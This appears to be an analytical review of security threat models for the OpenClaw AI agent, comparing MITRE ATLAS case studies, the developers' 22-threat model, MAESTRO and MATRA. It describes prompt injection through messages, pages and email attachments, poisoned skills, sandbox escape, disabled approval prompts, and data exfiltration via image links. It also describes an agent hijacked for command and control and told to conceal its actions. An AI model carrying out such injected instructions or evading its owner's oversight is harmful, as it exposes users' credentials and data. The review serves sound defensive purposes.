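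| One-click code execution (AML.CS0050) | DepthFirst, 1 February | Resource Development, Execution, Credential Access, Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation | None |
| Command and control (AML.CS0051) | HiddenLayer, 3 February | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Discovery, Defense Evasion, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Command and Control, Impact | None |

### The attack graph

MITRE combined the paths of all four attacks into one graph to show which techniques recurred. The report lists three: prompt injection (direct and indirect), AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Sundar (2026) calls the recurring techniques "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on" in the announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. A chokepoint is a step that many attacks have to pass through, so blocking it stops all of them.

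Prompt injection and tool invocation each appear in three of the four case studies, all except DepthFirst's. Changed configuration appears in two, DepthFirst's and HiddenLayer's. Some techniques the report does not single out appear at least as often, such as making something malicious look legitimate, which O'Reilly and HiddenLayer both did with their web addresses. But changed configuration deserves attention for its effects, since it removed the remaining protections in one of its two cases and made the attacker's control permanent in the other.

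None of the three is strictly a chokepoint, because no technique on the list appears in all four attacks. A perfect defence against prompt injection, for example, would not have protected an owner from DepthFirst's link.

The labels are also not consistent enough for the graph. O'Reilly typed his requests straight into the agents' chat window, which MITRE labelled as indirect prompt injection. HiddenLayer's planted instructions reached the model later through a file, and MITRE labelled that step as direct. By the usual definitions, the first should be direct and the second fits indirect better. The mistakes don't change the total for prompt injection, but they would mislead anyone using these cases to decide whether to worry more about who can message the agent or about what it reads.

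Tactics have a similar problem. In three cases the agent ran a shell command for the attacker, which MITRE put under Privilege Escalation in O'Reilly's two cases and under Execution in HiddenLayer's. ATLAS permits both because tool invocation can serve several goals, but an analyst who compared the cases by tactic would think they differed more than they do.

### The table of threats and protections

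The longest part of MITRE's report is a table, condensed here, that matches weaknesses in OpenClaw to techniques, maturity grades and mitigations. "Agent permissions" stands for two of MITRE's mitigations, one for privileged agents and one for agents that act for a single user.

| Tactic | Technique | Maturity | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application | Demonstrated | Guardrails; restricted tool calls |
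| Initial Access | Drive-by Compromise | Demonstrated | Guardrails; restricted tool calls; agent permissions |
| Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Realized | Tool permissions |
| Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Realized | Access control for stored models and data |
| Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link | Demonstrated | Still Under Investigation |
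| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: direct, indirect, triggered | Demonstrated | Guardrails; restricted tool calls |
| Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning: memory, thread | Demonstrated | Guardrails; logging; memory hardening; segmentation; agent permissions |
| Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host | Demonstrated | Still Under Investigation |
| Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Still Under Investigation |
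| Credential Access | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Tool permissions; agent permissions |
| Collection | Data from AI Services | Demonstrated | Human approval |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Realized | Human approval; guardrails; restricted tool calls |
| Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated | Human approval; guardrails; restricted tool calls; tool permissions |

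The table also covers model tampering, data destruction, and theft through the agent's own email or messaging tools, none of which were involved in the four cases. MITRE seems to have added these based on the agent's design. It notes, for instance, that OpenClaw stores text from web pages, users and skills in memory in the same way, without recording how far to trust each. The grades are not evidence about OpenClaw either, since MITRE explains that each technique had been demonstrated or realized "elsewhere in the wild".

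The table has no row for tool invocation in general, although MITRE says it is one of the three techniques that recurred. It also has no row for command and control, the subject of HiddenLayer's case.

### How the main protections would have fared

Several of MITRE's mitigations apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. Under these mitigations, an agent with unusual powers or several users should have only the permissions its tasks require. An agent acting for one person should have no permission that the person lacks. Tools that several agents share should inherit the restrictions of whichever agent calls them.

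The rule for single users does little to protect someone who runs OpenClaw at home, because the owner of a computer can already read every file and mailbox on it. To be safer, the agent would need fewer permissions than its owner, which would make it less useful. Limits on the agent also would not have protected the credentials O'Reilly found in configuration files, because he read them on the control page without going through the agent.

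Human approval means that a person confirms an action before the agent takes it. MITRE advises requiring more approval when more is at stake, because constant requests slow work down. Approval failed in two of the four cases. In the poisoned skill's case, the agent asked before running the command, and the user agreed because the web address looked genuine. In DepthFirst's case, the script switched off the approval prompts.

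O'Reilly told The Stack that by the tenth prompt people have stopped reading and click "Allow" to dismiss it. He also pointed out that a malicious skill can have the agent explain, in its usual friendly tone, why a dangerous action is necessary. The user then relies on advice from a program that is already following the attacker's instructions. Approval can still help. A prompt that appears only before a rare and serious action is more likely to be read, which supports MITRE's advice, though neither O'Reilly nor MITRE offers measurements.

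A third protection is for the runtime to block tool calls, or require confirmation for them, once untrusted data has entered the context. This would have worked well against HiddenLayer's attack, because the agent could not have run the script on its own after reading the malicious page. It would have stopped the poisoned skill only if the runtime treated installed skills as untrusted. It would not have stopped O'Reilly's commands on the control page, which looked like the owner's, or DepthFirst's script, which did not need the model. The restriction would also severely hamper an agent whose everyday work is reading web pages and email and then acting on them.

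The report lists this restriction as a mitigation for prompt injection. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE instead links it to tool invocation, exfiltration and data destruction. That is more accurate, because the restriction limits what an injection can do but doesn't prevent it.

Memory hardening protects whatever an agent stores between conversations. By July 2026 MITRE's description included controls on who may write to memory, limits on how often it changes, a record of where each entry came from, and the ability to quarantine a bad entry or return to an earlier version. These address the weakness MITRE found in OpenClaw's memory. HiddenLayer's script, however, changed a file in the agent's working folder from the command line, so protecting only what OpenClaw calls memory would have left that file open. MITRE classed this as a configuration change, a technique it does not link to memory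 hardening.

The remaining entries are more general. Guardrails filter a model's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls. Logging helps an owner notice an attack or work out afterwards what happened. Segmentation separates tools and data sources, for example with sandboxes, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically get the rest.

The three techniques marked "Still Under Investigation" are the malicious link, the sandbox escape (Escape to Host) and the changed settings, all from DepthFirst's attack. MITRE had the least advice for this attack, which depended less on the model than the other three did. By July it had linked only one mitigation to the changed settings, which was to hire or set up a red team to look for the problem. It had linked none to the sandbox escape, and none specifically to malicious links.

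### Seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw"

MITRE states that its investigation "discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw" but does not say which seven, and the table does not mark them. The claim as worded is hard to reconcile with the data file.

MITRE created four numbered techniques on 30 January 2026 that remain in its catalogue. Escape to Host (AML.T0105) covers breaking out of a container or virtual machine to reach the computer underneath. Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) and Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) cover using software flaws to steal credentials or get around security features. All three link to techniques in ATT&CK, and MITRE lists them as applying to enterprise systems but doesn't mention agentic AI there. DepthFirst's attack uses all three. Container escapes predate OpenClaw, but MITRE's example under Escape to Host closely matches DepthFirst's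 attack, with an attacker changing an agent's settings so that its tools run outside the sandbox.

The fourth, MITRE's *AI Agent* (AML.T0108), is new in substance. It describes an attacker who uses an agent already on the victim's system for command and control. Normally an attacker has to install a program that waits for orders, but an agent with a shell and a web connection can do the same job if the attacker changes its instructions. MITRE adds that the attacker may tell the agent not to report what it is doing. The entry refers to AI agents in general, so it would cover any agent with similar tools.

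Other candidates for the seven fit no better. Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) matches a different case that MITRE added the same week, in which somebody hid code in an Amazon programming tool to launch a destructive agent. Three techniques in the report's table (prompts that enter through public applications, credential harvesting through tools, and data destruction) date from October and November 2025. The identifier AML.T0104 is missing from the sequence in the July edition, so MITRE may have withdrawn or merged an entry that it counted in February.

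The dates also complicate the claim. MITRE dates the command-and-control entry to 30 January, four days before the date it gives for HiddenLayer's demonstration, and the Escape to Host entry to two days before the date it gives for DepthFirst's. MITRE may have known about the research in advance or drawn the entries from elsewhere. It is more defensible to say that the study of OpenClaw led MITRE to add or revise about seven entries. These are useful for mapping other agents too, so they are not unique to OpenClaw.

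### What four cases can show about frequency

The report recommends concentrating on the most frequently observed techniques to "prioritize the most likely vulnerabilities", and using maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. Sundar's announcement also has "Likeliest" in its title. Four demonstrations cannot support either document's claims about likelihood, and under MITRE's own definitions a technique needs to work only once to earn a maturity grade.

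Four cases are a tiny sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all attacks on OpenClaw, a technique that appeared in three of them could, with the usual 95% confidence, be used in anywhere from about 19% to 99% of attacks. The cases were also far from a random sample. Researchers look for new and striking weaknesses because those are the ones worth publishing, whereas criminals have no reason to prefer a novel attack to a dull one that works. One person was also responsible for half of the cases.

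Two numbers in the cases come from outside a laboratory. Hundreds of control interfaces were exposed, but that count doesn't show how many were compromised. Sixteen people ran O'Reilly's skill, which shows that strangers will install something because it looks popular. But he had pushed it up the rankings by fraud, so the number is a poor guide to how many people an ordinary malicious skill would reach.

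The four cases show that each attack was possible against real software, within about ten days of the others. That is reason enough to act when a program holds its owner's passwords. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI security, goes further and describes the four as "confirmed attack cases" without separating exercises from intrusions.

There was already evidence of attackers abusing OpenClaw skills when MITRE published its report. Four days earlier, on 5 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reported five techniques that attackers were using through skills, including data theft and instructions that change how an agent behaves the next time it starts. Unit 42, the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, later counted several malicious campaigns from the same period. MITRE's four cases all came from researchers,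 and the only one that involved a skill was O'Reilly's harmless experiment.

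## February 2026: OpenClaw publishes its own threat model

OpenClaw's developers published their own threat model on 8 February 2026, the day before the date on MITRE's report. MITRE started with four attacks and identified the techniques behind them. OpenClaw's developers instead went through their software's design and listed what an attacker could do at each point, whether or not anyone had done it.

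The threat model (OpenClaw, 2026) is labelled version 1.0-draft and dated 4 February, but the file's history shows that it was added to the project four days later. The change that added it, OpenClaw's *add security & trust documentation*, credits Jamieson O'Reilly as a co-author. O'Reilly had carried out two of MITRE's four attacks in late January, and within two weeks he was OpenClaw's lead security adviser. OpenClaw announced his role together with a new scanning service for skills. In the same announcement, it promised a threat model, a security roadmap and a formal process for reporting flaws. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) also reported this promise.

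The threat model covers the agent runtime, the gateway, the messaging channels, the skill registry ClawHub and, in part, the owner's phone and desktop apps. It also covers servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. According to OpenClaw (2026), nothing is explicitly out of scope, but none of the 22 threats mentions MCP servers. Each threat involves an attacker or a malicious skill, so the list leaves out damage an agent does by mistake.

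### Five trust boundaries

The threat model divides the system more finely than OpenClaw's general security documentation does, into five boundaries.

The channel access boundary separates the gateway from the messaging services, which the developers treat as untrusted. The gateway relies on pairing and on AllowFrom, the owner's list of permitted senders. Anyone who connects to the gateway directly needs a token, a password or a login through Tailscale, a private networking service. All of these protections check who is writing but not what the message contains.

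Session isolation keeps one person's conversation out of another's. The gateway stores each conversation under a key made of the agent, channel and sender, so a colleague's Slack message should not end up in the owner's Telegram history. Each agent also has its own policy on which tools it may use, and a transcript that helps the owner work out afterwards what happened. However, direct messages share one session by default, so if several people can message the agent, their conversations are isolated only if the owner changes that setting.

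At the tool execution boundary, commands run either in a sandboxed Docker container or directly on the host, where the runtime can prompt the owner to approve them. Commands can also run on other devices that the owner has connected to the gateway. On these devices, according to *formal verification*, another page of OpenClaw's documentation, a command must be on a list of permitted commands, and the owner must approve it if approvals are switched on. Each approval works only once, a property that OpenClaw's developers checked in a mathematical model of the software, not in the software itself.

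The same boundary has a defence against server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a program to contact addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly, such as the settings page of a home router. The runtime blocks internal addresses. When it checks a web address, it also fixes the IP address behind it so that it cannot change before the request.

The external content boundary covers web pages, emails and webhooks, which are automatic notices from other online services. Its protections are the tags and the notice that mark such text as untrusted. It is the only one of the five boundaries whose protections consist entirely of text in the model's input.

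The supply chain boundary is ClawHub. Publishers need a GitHub account of a minimum age, every skill must have a version number and a file of instructions, and software flags suspicious submissions by matching patterns. OpenClaw rates these pattern checks low for effectiveness. It rates a limit on skill size and a check on file paths high, but those two prevent malformed packages from filling a disk or writing files where they should not, so a skill of normal size with harmful instructions passes both.

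The draft describes scanning by VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, as "coming soon". OpenClaw had announced before the draft appeared that the service scanned every skill published on ClawHub. OpenClaw also warned in the announcement that a skill that tells the agent in plain language to do something harmful would not trigger a virus signature.

### Six data flows

The threat model lists six movements of data, each with a protection:

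| From | To | Data | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Gateway | User messages | Encryption in transit, list of allowed senders |
| Gateway | Agent | Routed messages | Session isolation |
| Agent | Tools | Tool calls | Tool policy |
| Agent | Outside addresses | Web requests | SSRF blocking |
| ClawHub | Agent | Skill code | Moderation and scanning |
| Agent | Channel | Replies | Output filtering |

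Encryption stops somebody on the network from reading or altering a message between the channel and the gateway, but it does not stop a permitted sender from sending a harmful one. The tool policy limits which tools the agent may call, and it is useful because it does not depend on what the model has read.

None of the six listed flows runs from outside addresses back to the agent. In the Telegram example, the table includes the request for the conference page but not the page's text, which could carry an injection. The table also omits the results that other tools return. The developers knew about the danger, since they drew a boundary for external content, but an analyst who worked only from the six flows would miss the main route for indirect injection.

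The developers' table of flows also seems to count an output filter that they had not yet built. For the threat of harmful or offensive replies, they list only the model provider's content policies as a current protection, and they recommend adding an output filter.

### The 22 threats

Each threat has an ATLAS label, a list of current protections, a rating of residual risk with a short reason, and recommendations. In the table, "exec" is OpenClaw's term for running shell commands.

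| Tactic | Threat | ATLAS label | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Agent endpoint discovery | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | Medium |
| Reconnaissance | Channel integration probing | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | Low |
| Initial Access | Pairing code interception | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Medium |
| Initial Access | AllowFrom spoofing | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Medium |
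| Initial Access | Token theft | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | High |
| Execution | Direct prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) | Critical |
| Execution | Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | High |
| Execution | Tool argument injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) | High |
| Execution | Exec approval bypass | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | High |
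| Persistence | Malicious skill installation | Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | Critical |
| Persistence | Skill update poisoning | Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | High |
| Persistence | Agent configuration tampering | Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Medium |
| Defense Evasion | Moderation pattern bypass | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | High |
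| Defense Evasion | Content wrapper escape | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Medium |
| Discovery | Tool enumeration | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Low |
| Discovery | Session data extraction | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Medium |
| Collection and Exfiltration | Data theft via web fetch | Collection (AML.T0009) | High |
| Collection and Exfiltration | Unauthorized message sending | Collection (AML.T0009) | Medium |
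| Collection and Exfiltration | Credential harvesting | Collection (AML.T0009) | Critical |
| Impact | Unauthorized command execution | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Critical |
| Impact | Resource exhaustion | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | High |
| Impact | Reputation damage | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Medium |

Nine labels cover all 22 threats, and none of the nine is a technique that MITRE had written for agents since September 2025.

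### Finding the agent and getting past the gateway

In channel integration probing, an attacker sends ordinary messages to accounts and judges from the replies which ones an AI runs. OpenClaw lists no protection against this and suggests varying the agent's reply time. That would do little under the default settings, because the agent answers unknown senders with a pairing code, which already suggests that the account is automated. The low rating for this threat still seems reasonable, since an attacker who has found an agent must still get past the gateway.

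The draft describes pairing code interception as the theft of a code during a 30-second grace period. That figure was wrong for messages, since OpenClaw's *Pairing* (2026), from 22 January, already gave the codes a lifetime of one hour. The edit history in OpenClaw's *Threat Model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026) shows that the 30 seconds were still in the draft on 18 March. The developers later corrected the window to an hour for messages and five minutes for devices, but kept the document's date of 4 February. They left the likelihood at low and the residual risk at medium, so either the length of the window had never affected the ratings or nobody estimated them again.

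The length may indeed matter little for messages. In OpenClaw's description, the agent sends the code to the stranger, and the owner admits that stranger by approving the code. Someone else who intercepts the code gains nothing unless they can also approve it. The more realistic danger is that a stranger asks for access and talks the owner into approving it, and the threat model includes deception among the possible routes. Interception is a more serious problem for devices, because the setup code contains a temporary access token. OpenClaw tells owners to treat that code like a password while it is valid.

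AllowFrom spoofing means posing as somebody on the owner's list of accepted senders. The gateway relies on the messaging service to identify the sender, and some services make it easier than others to fake a phone number or imitate a username. An agent connected to several channels is therefore about as secure as the weakest of them. OpenClaw recommends cryptographic proof of the sender's identity where a channel allows it. This would not help if an attacker had taken over a permitted sender's phone.

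### Injection through messages and pages

Direct prompt injection has the highest rating because the runtime only detects suspicious patterns in messages and does not block them. Indirect injection, through a fetched page or an email, has a lower rating. OpenClaw bases this rating on the fact that the model may ignore the tags and the notice around the text.

The developers rank direct injection above indirect injection, which is open to question. They rate both as highly likely but give direct injection critical impact and indirect injection only high impact. Pairing blocks strangers' direct messages but not the pages and emails the agent reads. The model has the same tools in both cases, so a successful injection of either kind can do the same damage. The model may be more likely to follow a message from a permitted sender than a page marked as untrusted, but that would be a difference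 in likelihood rather than impact.

Tool argument injection is a subtler case, in which the agent uses the tool its owner wanted but with a value the attacker chose. If the owner asks the agent to email a summary of a web page to a colleague, text on the page might change the recipient. A policy that only lists permitted tools would not block this, because the email tool is permitted. OpenClaw relies on approval prompts here and admits that they depend on the user's judgment. It also recommends parameterised tool calls, which would stop injected text from changing the structure of a call, as parameterised queries do in SQL, but would not stop it from supplying a different valid email address.

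### Skills and their updates

OpenClaw gives malicious skills a critical rating because it had no sandbox for skills and only limited review. The same weakness lets skills harvest credentials, since their code runs with the agent's privileges and can read the credentials in its configuration files. OpenClaw lists no protection specific to skills.

In skill update poisoning, an attacker takes over a popular skill and publishes a harmful new version. Reading the original carefully does not protect the owner if the agent then updates the skill automatically. OpenClaw currently fingerprints versions, which shows that a skill has changed but not whether the change is harmful. Pinning (staying on a chosen version) is the most direct of the remedies it proposes, but the owner would miss security fixes. Signed updates would stop an attacker who had stolen a publisher's account without the signing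 key, but not a publisher who was dishonest from the start.

### Outgoing messages

In unauthorized message sending, an injected instruction makes the agent send private information to the attacker through one of the owner's channels. The service and any recipient see a message from the owner's account. OpenClaw says it already restricts outgoing messages but concedes that an attacker may get around the restrictions. It recommends asking the owner before the agent writes to anyone new.

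That would have helped in the Telegram example, where the agent had no reason to write to a stranger. It would not protect against an attacker who is already a contact or who belongs to a group chat the agent uses. It also would not stop a false message to the owner's employer.

### Likelihood, impact and the three threats at the top

OpenClaw rates 13 of the 22 threats for likelihood and impact, and combines the two ratings into a risk level. Its *Contributing to the threat model* defines four levels. A risk is critical if it means full compromise of the system, or if it has high likelihood and critical impact. A risk is high if significant damage is likely, or if it has medium likelihood and critical impact. Medium applies to moderate risks, or to those with low likelihood and high impact. Low applies to threats that are unlikely and limited in impact.

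| Likelihood | Impact | Threats, with their risk level |
|---|---|---|
| High | Critical | Direct prompt injection (Critical); malicious skill installation (Critical) |
| Medium | Critical | Credential harvesting (Critical); unauthorized command execution (High) |
| High | High | Indirect prompt injection (High) |
| Medium | High | Exec approval bypass, token theft, data theft via web fetch (all High) |
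| High | Medium | Resource exhaustion (High); moderation pattern bypass (Medium) |
| Low | High | Pairing code interception, AllowFrom spoofing, skill update poisoning (all Medium) |

The developers gave top priority to the three threats they rated critical: direct injection, malicious skills and credential harvesting. The first two qualify because they combine high likelihood with critical impact. Credential harvesting does not meet that test, and unauthorized command execution has the same likelihood and impact but a lower rating. Either could be rated critical only under the clause about full compromise, which fits an attacker who can run any command on the owner's computer better than one who steals passwords. If the developers had applied one rule consistently, two or four threats might have come first, depending on the rule.

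Resource exhaustion and moderation pattern bypass also have the same likelihood and impact but different levels. For three threats (command execution, moderation bypass and poisoned updates), the level in the matrix is lower than the residual risk in the threat's own entry. If the matrix shows the risk before protections, the residual risk cannot be higher, and if it shows the risk after protections, the two should agree.

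OpenClaw gives no reason for leaving the other nine threats out. Most have a low or medium residual risk, but tool argument injection has a high residual risk. Agent endpoint discovery, the search for gateways open to the internet, is also missing, although the project had some of its best evidence for this threat. O'Reilly had reported hundreds of exposed control pages two weeks earlier.

The developers also made ten recommendations. The most urgent were to complete the VirusTotal scanning, build a sandbox for skills and check the agent's output before sensitive actions. The scanning was soon in place, but OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a later revision, still reports no sandbox around an installed skill. None of the ten recommendations mentions unauthorized command execution. In the entry for that threat, the developers advise making the sandbox the default, which would limit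 the damage from nearly every injection, but they did not include this among the ten.

### Three attack chains

The threat model joins some of the threats into three sequences:

- Skill-based data theft: malicious skill installation → moderation pattern bypass → credential harvesting.
- Prompt injection to remote code execution: direct prompt injection → exec approval bypass → unauthorized command execution.
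- Indirect injection via fetched content: indirect prompt injection → data theft via web fetch → external exfiltration.

A chain shows where one protection could stop a whole attack. A sandbox that kept skills away from passwords would break the skill chain even if moderation failed. A list of approved web addresses would break the chain that starts with a fetched page, unless the attacker could use an approved site. The code execution chain is written for a system with approvals on. If the owner has left them off, the attacker can skip the middle step.

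No attack chain in the threat model leads from a web page to lasting control of the agent, though HiddenLayer had demonstrated such an attack the day before the draft's date. The closest threat in the document is agent configuration tampering, which the developers rate as medium because it "requires local access". But the agent itself has local access, and it ran the script in HiddenLayer's attack.

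### What insiders could and could not judge

The developers' main advantage was that they knew the code. They name the nine source files that matter most for security, such as those that handle command approvals and gateway logins, so readers can check the protections themselves. They could also be definite about gaps. For four threats they list no protection, or none specific to the problem, and they concede that the gateway stored tokens unencrypted and did not limit how many messages a person could send. OpenClaw gave its own software four critical ratings and, unlike a seller of security products, had no commercial reason to do so.

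The ratings are much less well supported than the descriptions. OpenClaw defines the risk levels but not what makes a likelihood high or medium, and it cites no incident counts or tests. It also doesn't specify which attacker or owner settings the ratings assume. Direct injection gets the same rating for every agent, though it might well be likely for one open to everybody and unlikely for one that answers only its owner. The maintainers assign all the ratings, including those for threats that outsiders propose. The levels are best read as the developers' priorities, and they are a poor guide to how often these attacks happen.

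Two days before publishing the draft, the developers had created a separate repository for OpenClaw's trust website, with its own list of threats. ai-hpc's *Lecture 41*, a page of course material, counts 37 threats in the website's list, six of them critical. They include memory poisoning, which is missing from the draft's 22 threats even though MITRE had published a technique for it in September. Citing "OpenClaw's threat model" for the number or range of threats is therefore ambiguous unless the citation specifies which list was used.

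After an audit of the code, thebenignhacker proposed eight more threats, two of them critical, in *Add credential, supply chain, and TOCTOU threat entries from security audit*. The proposal's numbering continues from a list longer than the 22, so even that longer list had gaps. OpenClaw had already fixed six of the eight problems, including one that exposed credentials through the gateway's configuration. Most of the eight were specific mistakes in the code, which a design review is unlikely to find even if the reviewers know the system well.

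## February to May 2026: other frameworks are applied to the same agent

MITRE's report and OpenClaw's own threat model both list things an attacker might do. In February 2026, Ken Huang, who runs DistributedApps.ai, instead examined OpenClaw's code layer by layer. In May, researchers at KU Leuven and four other institutions started with the harm a small business could suffer and worked back to its causes. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, had already listed the ten main risks of AI agents in December 2025. That list is not specific to OpenClaw, but people also use it for threat modelling.

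### MAESTRO's seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced the MAESTRO method (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). Huang compared six older methods and found that none covered agents well. One of them, Microsoft's STRIDE, sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it does not cover an agent's unpredictable decisions. He also argues that the older methods generally neglect agents whose goals depart from their purpose and agents that collude or compete with each other.

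MAESTRO divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers. The analyst looks for threats in each layer, then for attacks that cross between layers. A year later, *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) used the layers to list 39 threats to OpenClaw and rated 11 of them critical.

| Layer | What it covers | Threats | One of Huang's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language models | 5 | Prompt injection through messaging channels (Critical) |
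| 2. Data operations | Stored data, including memory | 6 | Credentials stored without encryption (Critical) |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software that turns a model into an agent | 6 | Creation of unauthorised sub-agents (High) |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Computers and networks the agent runs on | 6 | Gateway open to the network (Critical) |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing, logging and monitoring | 5 | No detection of unusual behaviour (Medium) |
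| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply across the other layers | 6 | Direct messages open to anyone (Critical) |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Marketplaces, other agents and outside applications | 5 | Malicious plugin (Critical) |

The fifth layer adds the most to the ATLAS mappings. Two of its threats are that OpenClaw had no way to detect unusual tool use while the agent was running and no regular safety tests. An ATLAS technique is something an attacker does, so missing monitoring cannot be one. An analyst using ATLAS could still find that gap by going through the mitigations, which include logging, but would have to think to look there.

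Huang's third layer covers sub-agents, which are sessions that an OpenClaw agent can start to do part of a job. An attacker who has manipulated the main agent might have it start a sub-agent with wider permissions, or use one to get around a restriction. None of the 22 threats in OpenClaw's draft mentions sub-agents. The draft also omits memory poisoning, which Huang rates high.

Huang cites the source file for pairing and gives the correct lifetime for pairing codes, which OpenClaw's draft got wrong. He calculates that an eight-character code from a 29-character alphabet has about 500 billion possible values, and notes that each channel allows only three pending requests. Guessing a code is therefore unlikely to succeed, although he rates the threat medium.

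### Where the layers mislead

The number of threats depends partly on how Huang divided them. Huang lists access keys for language models in layer 1 and other credentials in layer 2, although both are in files on the same computer and the same thief could read them. The total of 39 threats is therefore not evidence that Huang searched more thoroughly than the developers who listed 22.

The meaning of Layer 6 changed between the two articles. In 2025 Huang assumed that agents would also work as security tools, and most of the layer's threats were attacks on those agents, such as poisoning their data. None of the six OpenClaw threats in that layer involves a security agent. They mostly concern who can message the agent and how it identifies them, so another analyst could reasonably have put them in a different layer.

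Huang's list of existing protections is less reliable than his list of threats. He writes under tool misuse that OpenClaw monitors tool use for anomalies, but under layer 5 that it has no such detection. He also says sessions are separate by default, which is not true for direct messages. Some of the other protections are recommendations, phrased as things that "should" happen. An owner who read the list as a description of the software would overestimate its security.

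Huang describes one attack that crosses several layers. The attacker gets in through an exposed gateway, reaches the stored sessions, plants text in the conversation history, and uses the manipulated agent to create sub-agents and influence others. OpenClaw's own three attack chains all begin with a skill or an injected prompt, so none of them covers this route. But an attacker who can already send the agent commands through the gateway has little need to poison its history, so the later steps matter mainly to one who wants to keep access after the owner closes the gateway.

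Huang gives each threat a severity rating but no separate likelihood, and doesn't explain how he chose the ratings. For example, he rates skill registry poisoning as medium, two weeks after VirusTotal reported that attackers were using skills to steal data.

### MATRA starts from the harm

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, object that lists of threats identify the kinds of problem that exist but not which ones matter in a company's own system. Their four-stage method, Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment (MATRA), adapts a risk assessment guide from the American standards agency NIST.

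The analyst first draws the system's data flows and lists its assets. The system's owner then rates the harm as low, moderate or high if each asset lost confidentiality (somebody reads it who shouldn't), integrity (somebody or something changes it wrongly) or availability (people who need it can't use it). High means major disruption or loss, with recovery that is slow or impossible. The worst realistic outcomes become the impact scenarios.

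In the third stage, the analyst builds an attack tree for each scenario. The harm is at the top. Below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for each objective, then the specific routes through this system, which Van hamme and colleagues call attack vectors. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and indirect prompt injection through a customer's support email is a vector. The analyst consults ATLAS, OWASP's lists and other catalogues to choose techniques, so MATRA has some of the same gaps as those catalogues.

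The last stage turns the tree into a number. For each vector, the analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill required, estimates the chance of success against existing protections, and combines the two in a lookup table to get a likelihood. An attacker needs only one working vector per objective, so each objective takes the likelihood of its easiest vector. All the objectives must succeed for the harm to occur, so the scenario takes the likelihood of its hardest objective:

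scenario likelihood = the minimum, over all objectives, of the maximum over that objective's vectors

Risk is this likelihood multiplied by impact, with low, moderate and high counting as 1, 2 and 3. A score of 9 is very high, 6 is high, 3 or 4 is moderate, 2 is low and 1 is very low.

The formula can be checked by hand, but it doesn't account for the number of vectors. If an attacker has five independent ways to get data out, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83%. The formula gives 30% because it takes only the maximum. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that it can underestimate risk in such cases, and advise analysts to look at the whole set of vectors as well as the easiest one.

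### A customer who wants other customers' records

Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary but realistic developer who runs an online booking service alone. The developer instructs an OpenClaw agent over Telegram, and the agent also reads and answers customer support email. It can run shell commands and query the live database, which the website, payment system and reporting dashboard share. The sandbox is off, as it is by default.

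This setup has seven assets and nine impact scenarios. Eight scenarios have high impact, including stolen access keys, messages sent to customers without permission, leaked customer records, and weakened security settings. The ninth, poisoned memory, has moderate impact. As with the matching ATLAS techniques, one malicious line in OpenClaw's memory file could lead to either poisoned memory or weakened security settings.

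In the tree that Van hamme and colleagues work through most fully, a malicious customer with little technical skill wants other customers' personal data. The customer can reach the agent legitimately, because the agent's job includes reading support email. To succeed, the customer must both change what the model does and get the data out.

For the first objective, the customer sends an email with instructions hidden in an attachment. Van hamme and colleagues rate this highly likely to work and assume that no control in their analysis changes that, because the agent is supposed to read these emails.

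For the second objective, the tree includes four ways out. They then consider what happens if the developer turns on the sandbox and cuts off its network access:

| Way out | Chance of success with the sandbox on | Further control |
|---|---|---|
| A network command run in the shell | Low | None needed |
| An email sent with the message tool | High | List of permitted recipients |
| An image in a Telegram reply, with the data in its web address | High | Cleaning of outgoing replies |
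| A link in a Telegram reply, with the data in its web address | Moderate, because someone must click it | Cleaning of outgoing replies |

The sandbox blocks only the first way out, because OpenClaw's message tool runs in the gateway, outside the container, and Telegram loads the image on the developer's own device. The easiest way out is therefore as easy as before. Both objectives stay rated high, and because impact is also high, the score is still 3 × 3 = 9.

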